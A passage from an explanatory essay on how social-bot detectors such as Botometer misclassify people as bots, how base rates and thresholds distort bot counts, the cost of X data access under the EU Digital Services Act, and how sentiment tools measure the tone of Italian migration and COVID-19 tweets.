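Nobody has measured the tree's sensitivity and specificity on the Italian accounts, but suppose, for illustration, that both were 95%. The base rate would then be (0.074 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90, or about 2.6%, which is about 3,370 bots. The tree would flag 3,200 of them, but it would also flag 5% of the 123,900 people, which is nearly 6,200. Only about a third of the flagged accounts would be bots, even though the tree classified about 95% of all accounts correctly, because people far outnumber bots.

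The table applies the formula to the same 7.4% with other error rates.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Bots among all accounts | Bots among flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 6.8% | 87% |
| 95% | 95% | 2.6% | 34% |
| 95% | 93% | 0.4% | 6% |
| 50% | 99% | 13.0% | 88% |
| 50% | 95% | 5.3% | 36% |

With sensitivity at 95%, lowering specificity from 99% to 93% cuts the estimated number of bots from about 8,600 to about 550. Few researchers know which of those specificities their detector has on new accounts. Here, however, specificity can't be much below 92.6%, because false positives alone would then exceed the 9,396 accounts flagged. Lower sensitivity raises the estimate. A tree trained on bought followers might well miss half the bots in a political debate, in which case there could be more bots than flagged accounts.

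The illustration also assumes that the tree wrongly flags people at the same rate in every group, and the Italian results contradict this. When Caldarelli and colleagues narrowed their data to 14,883 accounts connected by more retweets than chance would explain, the flagged share fell to about 2.5%. If the tree wrongly flagged 5% of people in every group, at least 5% of these accounts would have been flagged even with no bots left. So it must wrongly flag a smaller share of them. This may be because people active in a debate tend to have more followers, and the tree relies heavily on follower numbers. Any false positives are more likely among newcomers and people with small audiences.

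### What the mistakes do to a comparison of tone

Sentiment researchers ask whether bots' messages are more negative than people's. False positives can hide such a difference or create one, depending on which people the detector flags as bots.

Take the illustration with both error rates at 95%, and suppose that 70% of bots' messages are negative, compared with 40% of people's. If the detector flags people at random, the wrongly flagged ones are as negative as everyone else. Assuming that all accounts tweet equally often, the flagged group's share of negative messages is 0.34 × 70% + 0.66 × 40%, or about 50%. The other accounts are still at 40%, because they include hardly any bots. A true gap of 30 points has shrunk to 10. In general,

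measured gap = (share of bots among flagged accounts − share of bots among the rest) × true gap.

A poor detector may therefore make a large gap look small, and a study may find no gap because its flagged group contains too few bots.

Suppose bots are no more negative than other users, at 40%, but the people wrongly flagged as bots are unusually angry, at 70%. The figure for the flagged group is then 0.34 × 40% + 0.66 × 70%, or about 60%. Bots would appear 20 points more negative than people, although the whole difference is between the angry people who were flagged and the people who were not. If the angry people also tweet five times as often as the bots, they supply most of the flagged group's messages, and its figure rises to 67%.

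Very active people can look automated. Researchers studying the American debate about masks concluded that many of the users Botometer had flagged were simply "hyper-active". People who tweet about migration all day probably have strong opinions about it, and Botometer's use of sentiment features could add to the problem. A useful check would be to compare flagged accounts only with unflagged accounts that tweet equally often. If the gap in sentiment disappears, the detector was probably measuring how active people were.

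### Is the count circular?

Gallwitz and Kreil object that counting accounts above a threshold is circular reasoning. Their argument starts from Bayes' rule. If x stands for everything the detector knows about an account, the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes flags the account when

P(bot) × P(x | bot) > P(human) × P(x | human).

This means the detector should flag an account when the account's features are more than P(human) / P(bot) times as common among bots as among people. That ratio is 1 if half of all accounts are bots, but 19 if only 5% are. Choosing a threshold therefore amounts to assuming the share of accounts that are bots, which is what the study set out to measure. Keeping the default threshold doesn't avoid this, because the detector then carries over the proportions in its training data. Gallwitz and Kreil compare choosing the threshold to a trick in a satirical novel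 about hospital doctors, who get any blood pressure reading they like by tilting the patient's bed.

An earlier study of the 2017 German election had used a threshold of 76% and reported that 9.9% of the parties' followers were bots. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated it in May 2019 with the same threshold and got 51.8%. Lowering the threshold to 50% raised the figure to 67%. Repeating the study therefore changed the result by 42 points, compared with 15 points from lowering the threshold. A new version of Botometer had come out in 2018, and many followers had probably stopped tweeting since the election, but the comparison can't show how much each of these contributed.

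The charge is right about raw counts, but it is possible to estimate the number of bots without already knowing it. The best threshold for classifying individual accounts depends on the base rate, but the formula for correcting a count works at any threshold. Suppose that 5% of accounts are bots. A low threshold with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85% flags 19% of accounts. A high one with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98% flags 4.9%. The formula corrects both figures to 5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

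The correction needs error rates for the accounts under study, and rates from the training data aren't a reliable substitute. So Gallwitz and Kreil go too far in principle when they see "little hope" that tools like Botometer can estimate how common bots are, but their criticism is fair for studies that only count flagged accounts. Their suggestion that researchers pick thresholds to get the number of bots they expect is weaker, because they show how easy this would be but not that anyone has done it.

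Yang and colleagues agree that an arbitrary threshold is a problem. They prefer to compare the whole distribution of scores in two groups, for example accounts that tweet about migration and accounts that tweet about football. If the migration accounts score higher throughout, the difference is visible without a threshold, but it could still come from a different kind of human user, such as people who joined Twitter to argue about politics. When a study has to divide accounts into bots and people, they suggest trying several thresholds, as *Brexit and bots* does. This guards against a result that holds at only one threshold, but not against a detector that confuses angry people with bots at every threshold.

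For the most accurate results, they recommend labelling a batch of accounts from the debate itself and training a new classifier on them. The same labels could be used to estimate the missing error rates. Suppose researchers check 200 of the 9,396 flagged Italian accounts and 200 of the 117,879 others, which would take less than four hours at the half-minute or so per account that Varol's annotators took. If they find 68 bots among the flagged accounts they check and 2 among the others, the estimate for all the flagged accounts would be about 3,200 bots, give or take 600. The estimate for the other accounts would be about 1,200, but with only 2 cases to go on, the real number could be anywhere from about 140 to 4,200. Checking only flagged accounts would miss these bots, and checking enough of the others for a precise estimate would take thousands of labels.

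Labelling doesn't completely remove the circularity. Gallwitz and Kreil point out that annotators bring their own expectations, and someone who has read that half of all accounts are bots will find more of them. But other people can check a labelled sample if the researchers publish the list of accounts.

### Getting data from X since 2023

*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Twitter gave academics free access to its data until 2023. Researchers could therefore check someone else's bot count at little expense. After Twitter withdrew this access, many projects that relied on its data stopped, according to Yang and colleagues. For a time, the entry-level alternatives were almost useless for this kind of research. On an earlier price list, X allowed 100 reads a month for free and 10,000 on its Basic plan. At 10,000 a month, collecting the Italian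 migration tweets would have taken nine years.

In April 2026 X replaced its flat-rate plans, which cost $200 and $5,000, with payment by use (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). It now charges half a cent for each post that a program reads and one cent for each user profile. The charge for posts also applies to every post delivered by the live keyword stream, the kind of feed that Caldarelli and colleagues used (X, *How billing works*). At these rates, their 1,082,029 tweets would cost about $5,400, and the 127,275 profiles up to $1,300 more.

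A modest research grant could cover that if the detector uses only profiles. Reading the roughly 300 tweets per account that Botometer uses could add $190,000. It would take more than a year, because X limits pay-per-use customers to 3 million posts a month and refers anyone who wants more to its Enterprise plan. The 200 million coronavirus tweets behind the "nearly half" headline would cost $1 million at the standard price.

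Bot operators also pay if they post through the official interface. X charges 1.5 cents for a post and 20 cents for one with a link, so a bot that shares 50 news articles a day now costs $300 a month to run. Some operators have probably given up, and others may instead use software that controls an ordinary web browser. A 2019 estimate of the base rate is therefore a poor guide to X in 2026.

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets some researchers avoid the fees. Article 40(12) requires very large platforms to give eligible researchers access to public data. The Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán's guide, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, explains that researchers apply directly to the platform. They must be independent of commercial interests, able to protect the data, and studying "systemic risks" in the EU, which include threats to elections and public debate. A study of bots in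 the Italian migration debate would therefore have a good case. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, add that researchers need not belong to a university or live in the EU.

Marsh and Seiling report that in practice X was accepting only 4.7% of applications in May 2024 and had three part-time employees assessing them. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for its treatment of researchers. Two months later a Berlin appeal court ordered X to give the campaign group Democracy Reporting International free access, without quotas, for a study of the Hungarian election. The ruling doesn't bind other German courts, but Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), who work for the organisations that brought the case, argue in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that it lets researchers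 sue where they are based instead of in Ireland.

The company has since promised to give eligible researchers free access, process applications faster and stop forbidding them to scrape public posts (collect them with a program that reads the website). The Commission accepted this plan in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out, so the changes are due by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission consulted national regulators, who thought the plan insufficient. Samuel (2026) notes in *X's Data Access Remedies* that none of the applicants in a tracker kept by researchers had obtained direct access from X, and that the company's legal challenge was still pending.

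For now, scraping is risky for anyone whose eligibility X might dispute. X's 2026 terms set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone collects in a day without permission, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. Buying the same number of posts costs $5,000.

Free access may also leave out the accounts that matter most. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) compared the posts that Instagram and TikTok showed to test accounts during two elections with those the platforms' research services returned. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because TikTok had removed them for breaking its rules. The rate was about twice as high for political posts. X has promised "appropriate volumes" of data without defining the term. If its service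 also leaves out removed posts, researchers who collect late will again miss many of the bots that X has already caught.

None of this public data shows who saw a bot's posts. Researchers can use Article 40(4) to request exposure logs and moderation records (Ohme and Seiling, *Finally, Access*, 2026). They apply through national regulators, who began taking requests in October 2025. A team that applied for TikTok data on the opening day waited until February and then failed on five of seven criteria (DSA Observatory, *If at first you don't succeed*, 2026). By 19 May 2026 the regulators had received 49 applications (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Brandstätter reported the next day that no researcher had yet obtained any data (*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026).

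## How often detectors mistake people for bots

To correct a raw bot count, researchers need to know how often the detector is wrong about the accounts under study. Some have measured this by scoring accounts whose owners they already knew, and others by looking up flagged accounts one by one. Results on known accounts vary widely, but in five checks of accounts that Botometer had flagged in real samples, nearly all the accounts belonged to people or ordinary organisations.

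### Three months of daily scores

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer's third version on accounts that should have been easy to classify. The human accounts included those of 516 German members of parliament and 502 members of the US Congress. The bot accounts included 928 bots, many of them from Botwiki, an online collection of creative bots that mostly identify themselves as bots, and 27 more that post in German. They added 2,161 accounts that Varol's team had labelled by hand and that were also used to train Botometer. They scored all 4,134 accounts daily from 3 March to 2 June 2019.

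They began with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of bots flagged against the share of people flagged at each threshold, from the top of the scale down. A good detector catches most of the bots before it flags many people, so the curve climbs steeply and the area under it (AUC) is close to 1.

The AUC was 0.93 for the American politicians and the 928 bots, but 0.76 for the German politicians and the 27 German bots. Because 27 bots is a small sample, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also tested the German politicians against the 928 bots and got 0.77. The American test used the same 928 bots, so the drop from 0.93 comes entirely from the politicians. Botometer scored more of the German politicians as high as bots.

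Language is the obvious explanation for the gap between the two countries. These figures come from Botometer's "universal" score, which is meant to work in any language. With the score designed for English, the AUC for German politicians and German bots fell to 0.68. But the American result may also overstate Botometer's accuracy. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer classified 47% of members of Congress as bots in April 2018 and only 0.4% in May 2019, and they suspected that its makers had added these accounts to the training data in between. If so, some of the gap exists because Botometer was trained on the American politicians' accounts.

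The AUC is the same whether bots are common or rare, so it is a poor guide to how many flagged accounts are bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser therefore resampled their data to make populations of 100,000 accounts, 15% of them bots, and plotted precision (the share of flagged accounts that are bots) against recall (the share of bots that are flagged) at every threshold. They focused on 0.76, the cautious choice in the study of German party followers. With all the accounts combined, precision at that threshold was 59% and recall 20%, so Botometer would flag 3,000 of the 15,000 bots and about 2,100 of the 85,000 people. When the human accounts were all German politicians, precision was 24% and recall 10%, so it would flag 1,500 bots and about 4,750 people.

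Even the 59% precision holds only if 15% of accounts are bots. If 1% were, the same error rates would give a precision of about 8%. Using Botometer's "complete automation probability", which takes the base rate into account, made little difference. At a threshold of 0.25, precision was 55% and recall 29%.

The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the 928 bots scored above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another, as did 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the Americans. These figures overstate how much two studies would disagree, because they include accounts that crossed 0.76 on only one of the 92 days. Still, a researcher who scored the same accounts a month later would get a somewhat different list of bots.

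Botometer's makers suggested that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76 and found one such case, a woman whose Facebook posts also appeared automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted.

They also advise against comparing whole distributions of scores, which Yang and colleagues prefer to using thresholds. The distributions differed even between groups that contained only humans.

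### Why detectors do so well in their makers' tests

Detectors usually do much better than this when their makers test them. *Botometer 101* (2022), a guide for social scientists, reports an AUC of 0.99 for the fourth version on its own data. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) looks for the reason in the public datasets that researchers use to train and test detectors. It fits decision trees with at most four levels of questions to each dataset, to see how much of the detectors' success such simple rules can match.

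One of the most widely used datasets has 3,474 humans and 10,894 bots. Checking only whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" classified 98% of them correctly, while calling every account a bot would have been correct for 76%.

The humans in this dataset came from an earlier project on natural disasters. When people tweeted about an earthquake, an automated account replied and asked them for more information. The word therefore identifies people that project had contacted, and it would be useless for finding bots in a debate about migration.

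Other datasets have similar giveaways. In TwiBot-20, one of the main test sets for graph detectors, checking only whether an account is verified is enough to classify 82% of accounts correctly, just five points below the best detector Hays and colleagues could find. The team behind TwiBot-20 started from well-known users and automatically labelled every verified account as human. In the honeypot data that supplies Botometer's class of simple bots, the date an account opened is a strong clue, because the honeypots caught mostly new spam accounts over about eight months. On the *Fame for sale* data, which trained the detector for the Italian migration study, three levels of questions are enough to classify 98% of accounts correctly.

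Most of the classifiers that Hays and colleagues trained on a single dataset did no better than guessing on the others, although what a classifier learns from one dataset should work on the next if bots are simply easy to recognise. The classifiers were random forests that used only the numbers of followers, accounts followed, tweets and lists. The researchers then trained on all the datasets but one and tested on the one left out. The table gives some of the results as balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of bots and the percentage of humans classified correctly, for which guessing scores 50.

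| Dataset left out | Accounts from the other datasets | Accounts from the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gilani 2017 | 78 | 52 |
| RTbust 2019 | 76 | 53 |
| TwiBot-20 | 78 | 55 |
| Honeypot data (2011) | 71 | 57 |
| *Fame for sale* (2015) | 78 | 83 |
| "Earthquake" data (2017) | 75 | 84 |

The last two rows are exceptions because their datasets overlap. The "earthquake" data includes the fake followers from *Fame for sale*, so leaving out one dataset still leaves many of the same accounts in the training data.

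If simple rules work within each dataset but fail on the others, they probably reflect how each team found its accounts. Even bots of the same type differ between collections. Using one question, Hays's team could tell which of two batches of bought followers an account came from with 94% balanced accuracy. A decision tree trained on followers Cresci's team bought in 2013 may therefore fail to recognise followers from another seller.

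The makers of several detectors, including people behind both Botometer and *Fame for sale*, replied in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023). They argue that giveaways are inevitable because bots come in botnets, groups that one operator creates for one purpose, and because nobody can take a random sample of accounts whose owners are hiding them. This explains why the bots in a dataset resemble one another, but not why "earthquake" was a mark of the humans.

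They also consider it unfair to compare a rule fitted to one dataset with a general detector, and they point out that Hays's team tested only methods that learn from labelled accounts. The comparison would be unfair if Hays's team had proposed the rules as detectors, but the team used them to expose weaknesses in the data. The second objection limits the result, because methods that look for coordinated groups might transfer better. The result still applies to Botometer and the Italian tree, which both learn from labelled accounts.

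### Different detectors find different bots

Detectors trained on different collections will probably give different results for the same debate. *Bot, or not? Comparing three methods for detecting social bots in five political discourses* (Martini, Samula and colleagues, 2021) applied three methods to 122,884 accounts from political discussions in five Western democracies: Botometer, a program called Tweetbotornot, and "heavy automation", which classifies accounts by how much they post. The number of bots found depended strongly on the method.

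Detectors disagree partly because they flag different kinds of accounts. One well-known rule labels accounts that tweet 50 times a day as bots, while Botometer tends to give high bot scores to accounts that have gone quiet. Two such methods could report the same percentage of bots and agree on hardly any of the accounts. Comparing them can reveal that at least one is badly wrong, but not which. Sveanus (2020) ran five methods on three sets of Swedish political accounts, and Cresci and colleagues cite that thesis and Martini's study to warn that detectors are inconsistent.

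Disagreement is likely to be worse outside English. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser mention a Swedish team that found Botometer struggled with non-English tweets and got better results with its own classifier. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that most detectors are still developed on English data and that many used for other languages rely on classifiers trained on English. The tree in the Italian migration study is less prone to this problem because it doesn't use the text that accounts write and because about three-quarters of its human training accounts came from an Italian election debate.

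### Looking up the flagged accounts

Politicians and self-declared bots are unusual accounts. To find out how Botometer performs on ordinary ones, Gallwitz and Kreil read the tweets and conversations of accounts it had flagged, and checked when each account posted and which apps it used.

When the researchers repeated the German party study, they sorted the 270,572 flagged followers by score and took every 2,500th account, 109 in total. None was a social bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, and the researchers found that any new account with a single tweet gets a score close to the maximum. One of the flagged accounts belonged to a woman who followed the conservative CDU and whose only tweet, in 2017, asked Microsoft for help with her account.

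A keyword search leaves out most inactive accounts, so it should produce fewer of these errors. Gallwitz and Kreil tested this on a list of 197,971 flagged accounts that Adam Dunn and colleagues had shared from their study of vaccine tweets. They took every 1,500th account, 132 in all. Of these, 121 still existed, and 116 of those showed no sign of automation. The other five were a hospital doctor who used a service to post about hospital topics, a Dutch feed of research jobs, a feed of stories about pit bulls, an account that shared travel news and a program that retweeted anything tagged #GreenEnergy. None of the five was trying to spread criticism of vaccines.

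Many of the 116 worked in health, including paediatricians, a former director at the World Health Organization and the Canadian Academy of the History of Pharmacy. At least two others had entered the data by retweeting an appeal for a blood donor for a sick golden retriever, because the appeal contained the word "vaccinations". A sentiment study that used this list would have reported the tone of these users as the tone of bots.

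Two COVID-19 studies cited by Gallwitz and Kreil checked Botometer's results. A study of the American mask debate examined 500 random users and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29 of them. A study of opinions about vaccines checked all 68 accounts that Botometer had flagged in a sample of 675 and found one automated account, which shared articles from a personal blog. More recently, *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* examined every account that scored above 0.4 in its French sample of fake-news sharers and identified 11 of the 272 as suspected bots.

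| Accounts | Threshold | Flagged accounts checked | Automated or suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| German party followers | 0.76 | 109 | 0 |
| Vaccine tweets, 2017–2019 | 0.5 | 121 | 5 |
| American mask debate | Not stated | 29 | 0 |
| Opinions on COVID-19 vaccines | 0.5 | 68 | 1 |
| French sharers of fake news | 0.4 | 272 | 11 |

Of the 599 flagged accounts, 17 were or might have been automated, a precision of about 3%. The samples and thresholds differ too much for this average to mean much, but the individual results are all low. Gallwitz and Kreil had long criticised bot research, so their expectations might have influenced their own checks, but the French and COVID-19 teams found much the same in their own data.

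The mask study is especially useful because its researchers checked a random sample of everyone in the debate, not just the flagged accounts. Botometer wrongly flagged 29 of 500 people, so its specificity was about 94%. Counting flagged accounts would have given a bot rate of 5.8%, although the researchers found no bots when they checked the sample by hand.

### What the hand checks leave open

Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that the best estimate of the number of social bots following the German parties is zero, not the 83,000 implied by the original study. But finding no bots in a sample of 109 flagged accounts doesn't rule out that a small share are bots. If 2.7% of the flagged accounts, or about 7,300, were bots, a random sample of 109 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.973¹⁰⁹ ≈ 0.05).

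Gallwitz and Kreil also didn't check the unflagged accounts, so they couldn't count the bots that Botometer missed. They assume that Botometer does at least as well as random flagging, in which case bots should be no more common among the unflagged accounts than among the flagged ones. That assumption may be wrong for these followers. Botometer flagged 52% of them, so random flagging would have caught about 52% of the bots. In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test, Botometer caught only 20% of the bots at the same threshold. If it did no better here, 7,300 flagged bots would mean about 37,000 altogether, or 7% of the followers.

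That is an extreme case, not an estimate, but it shows how little we can learn about the total number of bots by checking flagged accounts. The random sample from the mask debate is more informative. Finding no bots among 500 users makes it unlikely that more than about 0.6% of users in that debate were bots that a careful reader could recognise.

Some bots may fool a careful reader. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser note that crowdworkers have missed the more sophisticated ones, but expect experienced researchers to do better. This risk matters less for accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil traced to a named doctor or institution than for anonymous ones. The 11 deleted accounts in the vaccine sample add further uncertainty, but even if all were bots, only 16 of the 132 sampled accounts (12%) would have been automated.

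### Did anyone find social bots?

Gallwitz and Kreil also write that they have "yet to see a single credible example of a malicious social bot", by which they mean an automated account that poses as a person to manipulate public opinion.

Cresci and colleagues object that this definition is much narrower than the one Botometer's makers use, which covers any account that is even partly automated. They also accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of changing their criteria as they went along, for example by counting accounts that automatically post news headlines as human. The definitions do differ, but this hardly affects the precision. Gallwitz and Kreil reported the five automated accounts in the vaccine sample separately, so a reader can count them as bots. In the party sample, they describe eight accounts that had posted to Twitter through Facebook, Instagram or a mobile game. Pressing a share button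 in a game is barely automation, but even counting all eight accounts as bots would raise the precision only from zero to 7%.

Cresci and colleagues have a better case that social bots exist. They cite studies whose findings led platforms to remove malicious bots, and others whose findings matched removals that platforms made independently. Removal doesn't prove that an account was automated, since platforms also suspend people. But one of the datasets that Hays's team examined consists of spam accounts that promoted a candidate in Rome's 2014 mayoral election. Katyal describes the bots in that line of research as engineered to look human, which is close to what Gallwitz and Kreil say they have never seen.

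Such bots exist, but that doesn't make Botometer's flags reliable. Cresci and colleagues themselves write that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem" and that no detector can find every type of bot. They object to the charge that nobody had systematically evaluated detectors, pointing out that most developers test theirs on labelled datasets. Given Hays's results, those tests are weak evidence of how well a detector works in a real debate. Both sides nevertheless want researchers to check flagged accounts by hand and publish the lists.

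### Tests of newer detectors

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser thought that Botometer's fourth version performed better overall but still had too little training data in other languages, and that its scores might still change over time. Repeating their test would not settle the matter because, according to *Botometer 101*, the accounts they used are now part of the training data.

Katyal wanted to test his 2026 detector, which uses account history, on TwiBot-20 but could not get the labels in time. He instead scored 100 unlabelled accounts and inspected the ones with the highest scores. In his original data, where 43% of accounts were bots, 93% of the accounts the detector flagged were bots. If only 5% of accounts were bots and the error rates stayed the same, that share would fall to about 48%.

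Some researchers still use Botometer without reporting a hand check. *The Niche Connectivity Paradox* (2025), a study of vaccine hesitancy, labelled every account that scored above 0.5 on Botometer's fourth version as a bot and excluded it. It used 0.5 because the scores fell into two clusters that separated at that point. But the fourth version pushes scores towards the two ends of the scale anyway, so the clusters are poor evidence that the data contained two kinds of account. If Botometer was as imprecise here as in the hand checks, most of the excluded accounts belonged to people.

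## What the share of positive messages measures and how far bots can move it

Identifying every bot in a debate would not show whether the bots had changed its tone. The argument's second premise is that bots' messages differ in tone from people's, and its third is that there are enough of them to shift overall sentiment. To test these premises, researchers need a sentiment score for every message, and they usually summarize the scores as the share of messages that are positive. Aletti and colleagues published this share for three sets of Italian tweets, both overall and for flagged accounts alone, which is enough to calculate how much the flagged accounts changed the overall share.

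### Scoring tone with a word list

The simplest method counts positive and negative words. Polyglot, the program Aletti's team used, has lists of these words for 136 languages. It scores each positive word +1, each negative word −1 and every other word 0. In an example from *Sentiment*, a page of Polyglot's documentation, the only positive or negative word in "The movie was really good" is "good".

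Chen and Skiena (2014) generated the Italian list automatically in *Building Sentiment Lexicons for All Major Languages*. They started from an English list and spread its labels through a network of 7.7 million words in different languages. For example, if "good" is labeled positive and linked to *buono*, then *buono* is labeled positive too. Just over half of the links came from Google's translation service, and most of the rest came from Wiktionary and from words with similar spellings. The resulting Italian list has 4,491 words, 36% of them positive.

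Chen and Skiena report that their lists agree with published ones on 95.7% of the words they share. For Italian, agreement was only 72% or 73%, depending on the algorithm. People arguing about migrants on Twitter also use many informal words, but the candidate words for the lists came from Wikipedia, which Chen and Skiena acknowledge contains few of them.

To score a whole page of text, Chen and Skiena calculate

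score = (positive words − negative words) / (positive words + negative words).

Aletti and colleagues report scores between −1 and 1, so they presumably scored tweets the same way. The formula ignores how strong a word is. "The movie was really good" gets 1, the highest possible score, because of the single word "good". "The movie was not good" would probably get 1 as well, since Chen and Skiena left the handling of negation for future work.

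Aletti's team counted a tweet as positive if it scored above 0.35 and as negative if it scored below −0.35, and dropped the rest. They say they chose 0.35 only because it divides the scale into three nearly equal parts. But a tweet with one, two or three listed words can only score −1, −1/3, 0, 1/3 or 1, so a cut-off of 0.35 keeps it only if those words are all positive or all negative. With two positive words and one negative word, for example, a tweet scores 0.33 and is dropped, whereas a cut-off of 0.3 would count it as positive. The team repeated its main analysis with cut-offs of 0 and 0.5, but tabulated the share of positive tweets only for 0.35.

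This step left Aletti's sample with only about a third of the tweets that Caldarelli and colleagues had collected. Just under half of the sample was positive, so the positive tweets in it made up about 17% of all the tweets collected.

The word list and the search terms can both affect the share of positive messages, so 50% does not mark a natural balance between good and bad feeling. Chen and Skiena warn against comparing raw scores across languages, because some lists contain a higher proportion of positive words than others. If the Italian list counts *naufragio* (shipwreck) as negative, every tweet that contains this search term has at least one negative word. Comparing two groups of tweets on the same topic, scored with the same list, is safer than interpreting either percentage alone.

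Some word lists, including VADER, a popular program for English, account for how strong a word is and whether it is emphasized. *Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, 2025) gives the example "Spot is a very good boy". If "good" scores 0.7 and "very" multiplies the next word's score by 1.15, then "very good" scores about 0.81.

### Trained models and language models

A trained model learns from labelled examples instead of a word list. *(Re)shaping online narratives* (Galgoczy, 2022) studied 13 million tweets about Donald Trump's first impeachment. Researchers labelled 3,000 tweets as negative, neutral or positive and used them to train BERT, a language model that had already learned general patterns of English from unlabelled text. BERT classified 74% of tweets correctly, compared with 66% for naive Bayes, an older method that treats each word as a separate clue.

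BERT is better than Naive Bayes at measuring the share of positive tweets, by much more than the gap in accuracy suggests. Naive Bayes found only 10% of the positive tweets, and 62% of the tweets it labelled positive were positive. It would therefore label about 16 tweets positive for every 100 positive tweets that exist (10% divided by 62%). BERT found 58% of the positive tweets, and 61% of its positive labels were correct, so it would label about 95. BERT still mislabelled many tweets, but the tweets it wrongly labelled positive nearly offset the positive ones it missed.

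A large language model can score tweets from a written description of the task, without any labelled examples. Griswold's team tested this on 626 tweets that ordinary users had posted about Joe Biden and Donald Trump around the 2020 election. Two people scored each tweet from −1 to 1 for its attitude to a candidate. The team then measured how closely each program's scores followed the human ones, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

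GPT-4 Omni, a model from 2024, reached 0.78. SiEBERT, a smaller model trained on labelled sentiment data, reached 0.54 on tweets that mentioned only Biden. VADER did worst on tweets that mentioned both men, where its scores for Biden had a correlation of −0.1, no better than guessing. But VADER measures the tone of a whole text, while the human scorers were judging which candidate the author favoured.

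### Tone, emotion and stance

Emotion is the particular feeling a text expresses, such as grief or anger. Stance is the author's position on a target, so one tweet can take different stances on migrants and the interior minister. The invented tweets below show how tone, emotion and stance can vary independently.

| Invented tweet | Tone | Emotion | Stance on letting migrants land |
|---|---|---|---|
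| "Another shipwreck. Heartbroken for those families." | Negative | Grief | Probably in favour |
| "Disgraceful. They let another boatload in today." | Negative | Anger | Against |
| "Wonderful news, the ports are closed at last!" | Positive | Joy | Against |
| "So proud of the crew who saved 47 people." | Positive | Pride | Probably in favour |

The tone of these tweets doesn't predict their stance. Suppose bots post one extra copy each of the second and third tweets. The share of tweets against letting migrants land rises from 50% to 67%, but the share of positive tweets stays at 50%. A study of tone would find that the bots had no effect.

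Researchers have often treated sentiment and stance as the same thing. Aletti and colleagues write that sentiment analysis is "also known as opinion mining", although their software does not measure opinions about migration. Hartland, Braun and colleagues (2025) write in *What you say and how you say it* that it is increasingly clear that researchers should measure the two separately.

Griswold's team also showed that a tweet's tone can be a poor measure of its author's stance. They collected 20,442 tweets about Biden or Trump by members of Congress, who nearly always support their own party's candidate. VADER gave Democrats' and Republicans' tweets about Biden similar scores, and the correlation between score and party was only 0.19. The correlation was 0.80 for GPT-4 Omni when the team asked it about the author's attitude to Biden. The GPT models did worse when the team asked for a tweet's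 overall sentiment, especially if the tweet mentioned both candidates.

The impeachment study has a similar problem. Galgoczy's team point out that Trump's own tweets were often negative, so a negative tweet about the impeachment may have repeated his message rather than attacked him.

In tweets about COVID-19, the words "positive" and "negative" can mislead sentiment software. "I tested positive" is bad news and "my mother's test was negative" is good news, but a simple word list may well score both the wrong way round. The Italian word *positivo* has the same double meaning. An account that automatically posts the daily number of new positives could therefore be scored as cheerful. BERT and larger language models can use the surrounding words to tell the meanings apart, but Polyglot scores each word on its own.

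### How bots change the overall share

The size of a composition effect follows from a weighted average. Let b be the fraction of messages that bots send, and let P_bot and P_human be the percentages of positive messages in the two groups. The overall percentage is

P_all = b × P_bot + (1 − b) × P_human.

Subtracting P_human from both sides gives the composition effect:

P_all − P_human = b × (P_bot − P_human).

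Bots' effect on the overall share of positive messages equals their share of all messages multiplied by the gap between the percentage of their messages that are positive and the percentage of people's. If 50% of people's messages and 30% of bots' messages are positive, and bots send 10% of the total, they lower the overall share by 0.1 × 20, or 2 percentage points. If the two percentages are the same, the effect is zero however many messages the bots send.

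Bots that are exactly as negative as people add to the number of negative tweets but don't change the percentage of tweets that are negative. To raise that percentage, bots must be more negative than people. This distinction matters for claims like the impeachment study's conclusion that bots played "a significant role" in the debate's negative tone.

Studies often report the overall percentage and the bots' percentage, but not the people's. Rearranging the weighted average gives a formula that needs only the figures they do report:

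P_all − P_human = b / (1 − b) × (P_bot − P_all).

### The Italian figures

Besides the migration tweets, Aletti and colleagues scored COVID-19 tweets from 21 February to 20 April 2020. *Flow of online misinformation during the peak of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Caldarelli, De Nicola and colleagues, 2021) had also analysed these tweets. To sample general traffic, Aletti's team used tweets from the first ten days of September 2019, collected by searching for the Italian vowels, which nearly every tweet contains.

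The last two rows of the table are calculations from the published figures, and "other accounts" means those the detector did not flag.

| | Migration | COVID-19 | General traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets with a clear tone | 367,367 | 2,037,584 | 3,164,620 |
| Sent by flagged accounts | 4,124 | 48,252 | 102,374 |
| Flagged accounts' share of tweets | 1.12% | 2.37% | 3.23% |
| Positive, all accounts | 49.60% | 50.58% | 63.26% |
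| Positive, flagged accounts | 47.97% | 54.00% | 63.79% |
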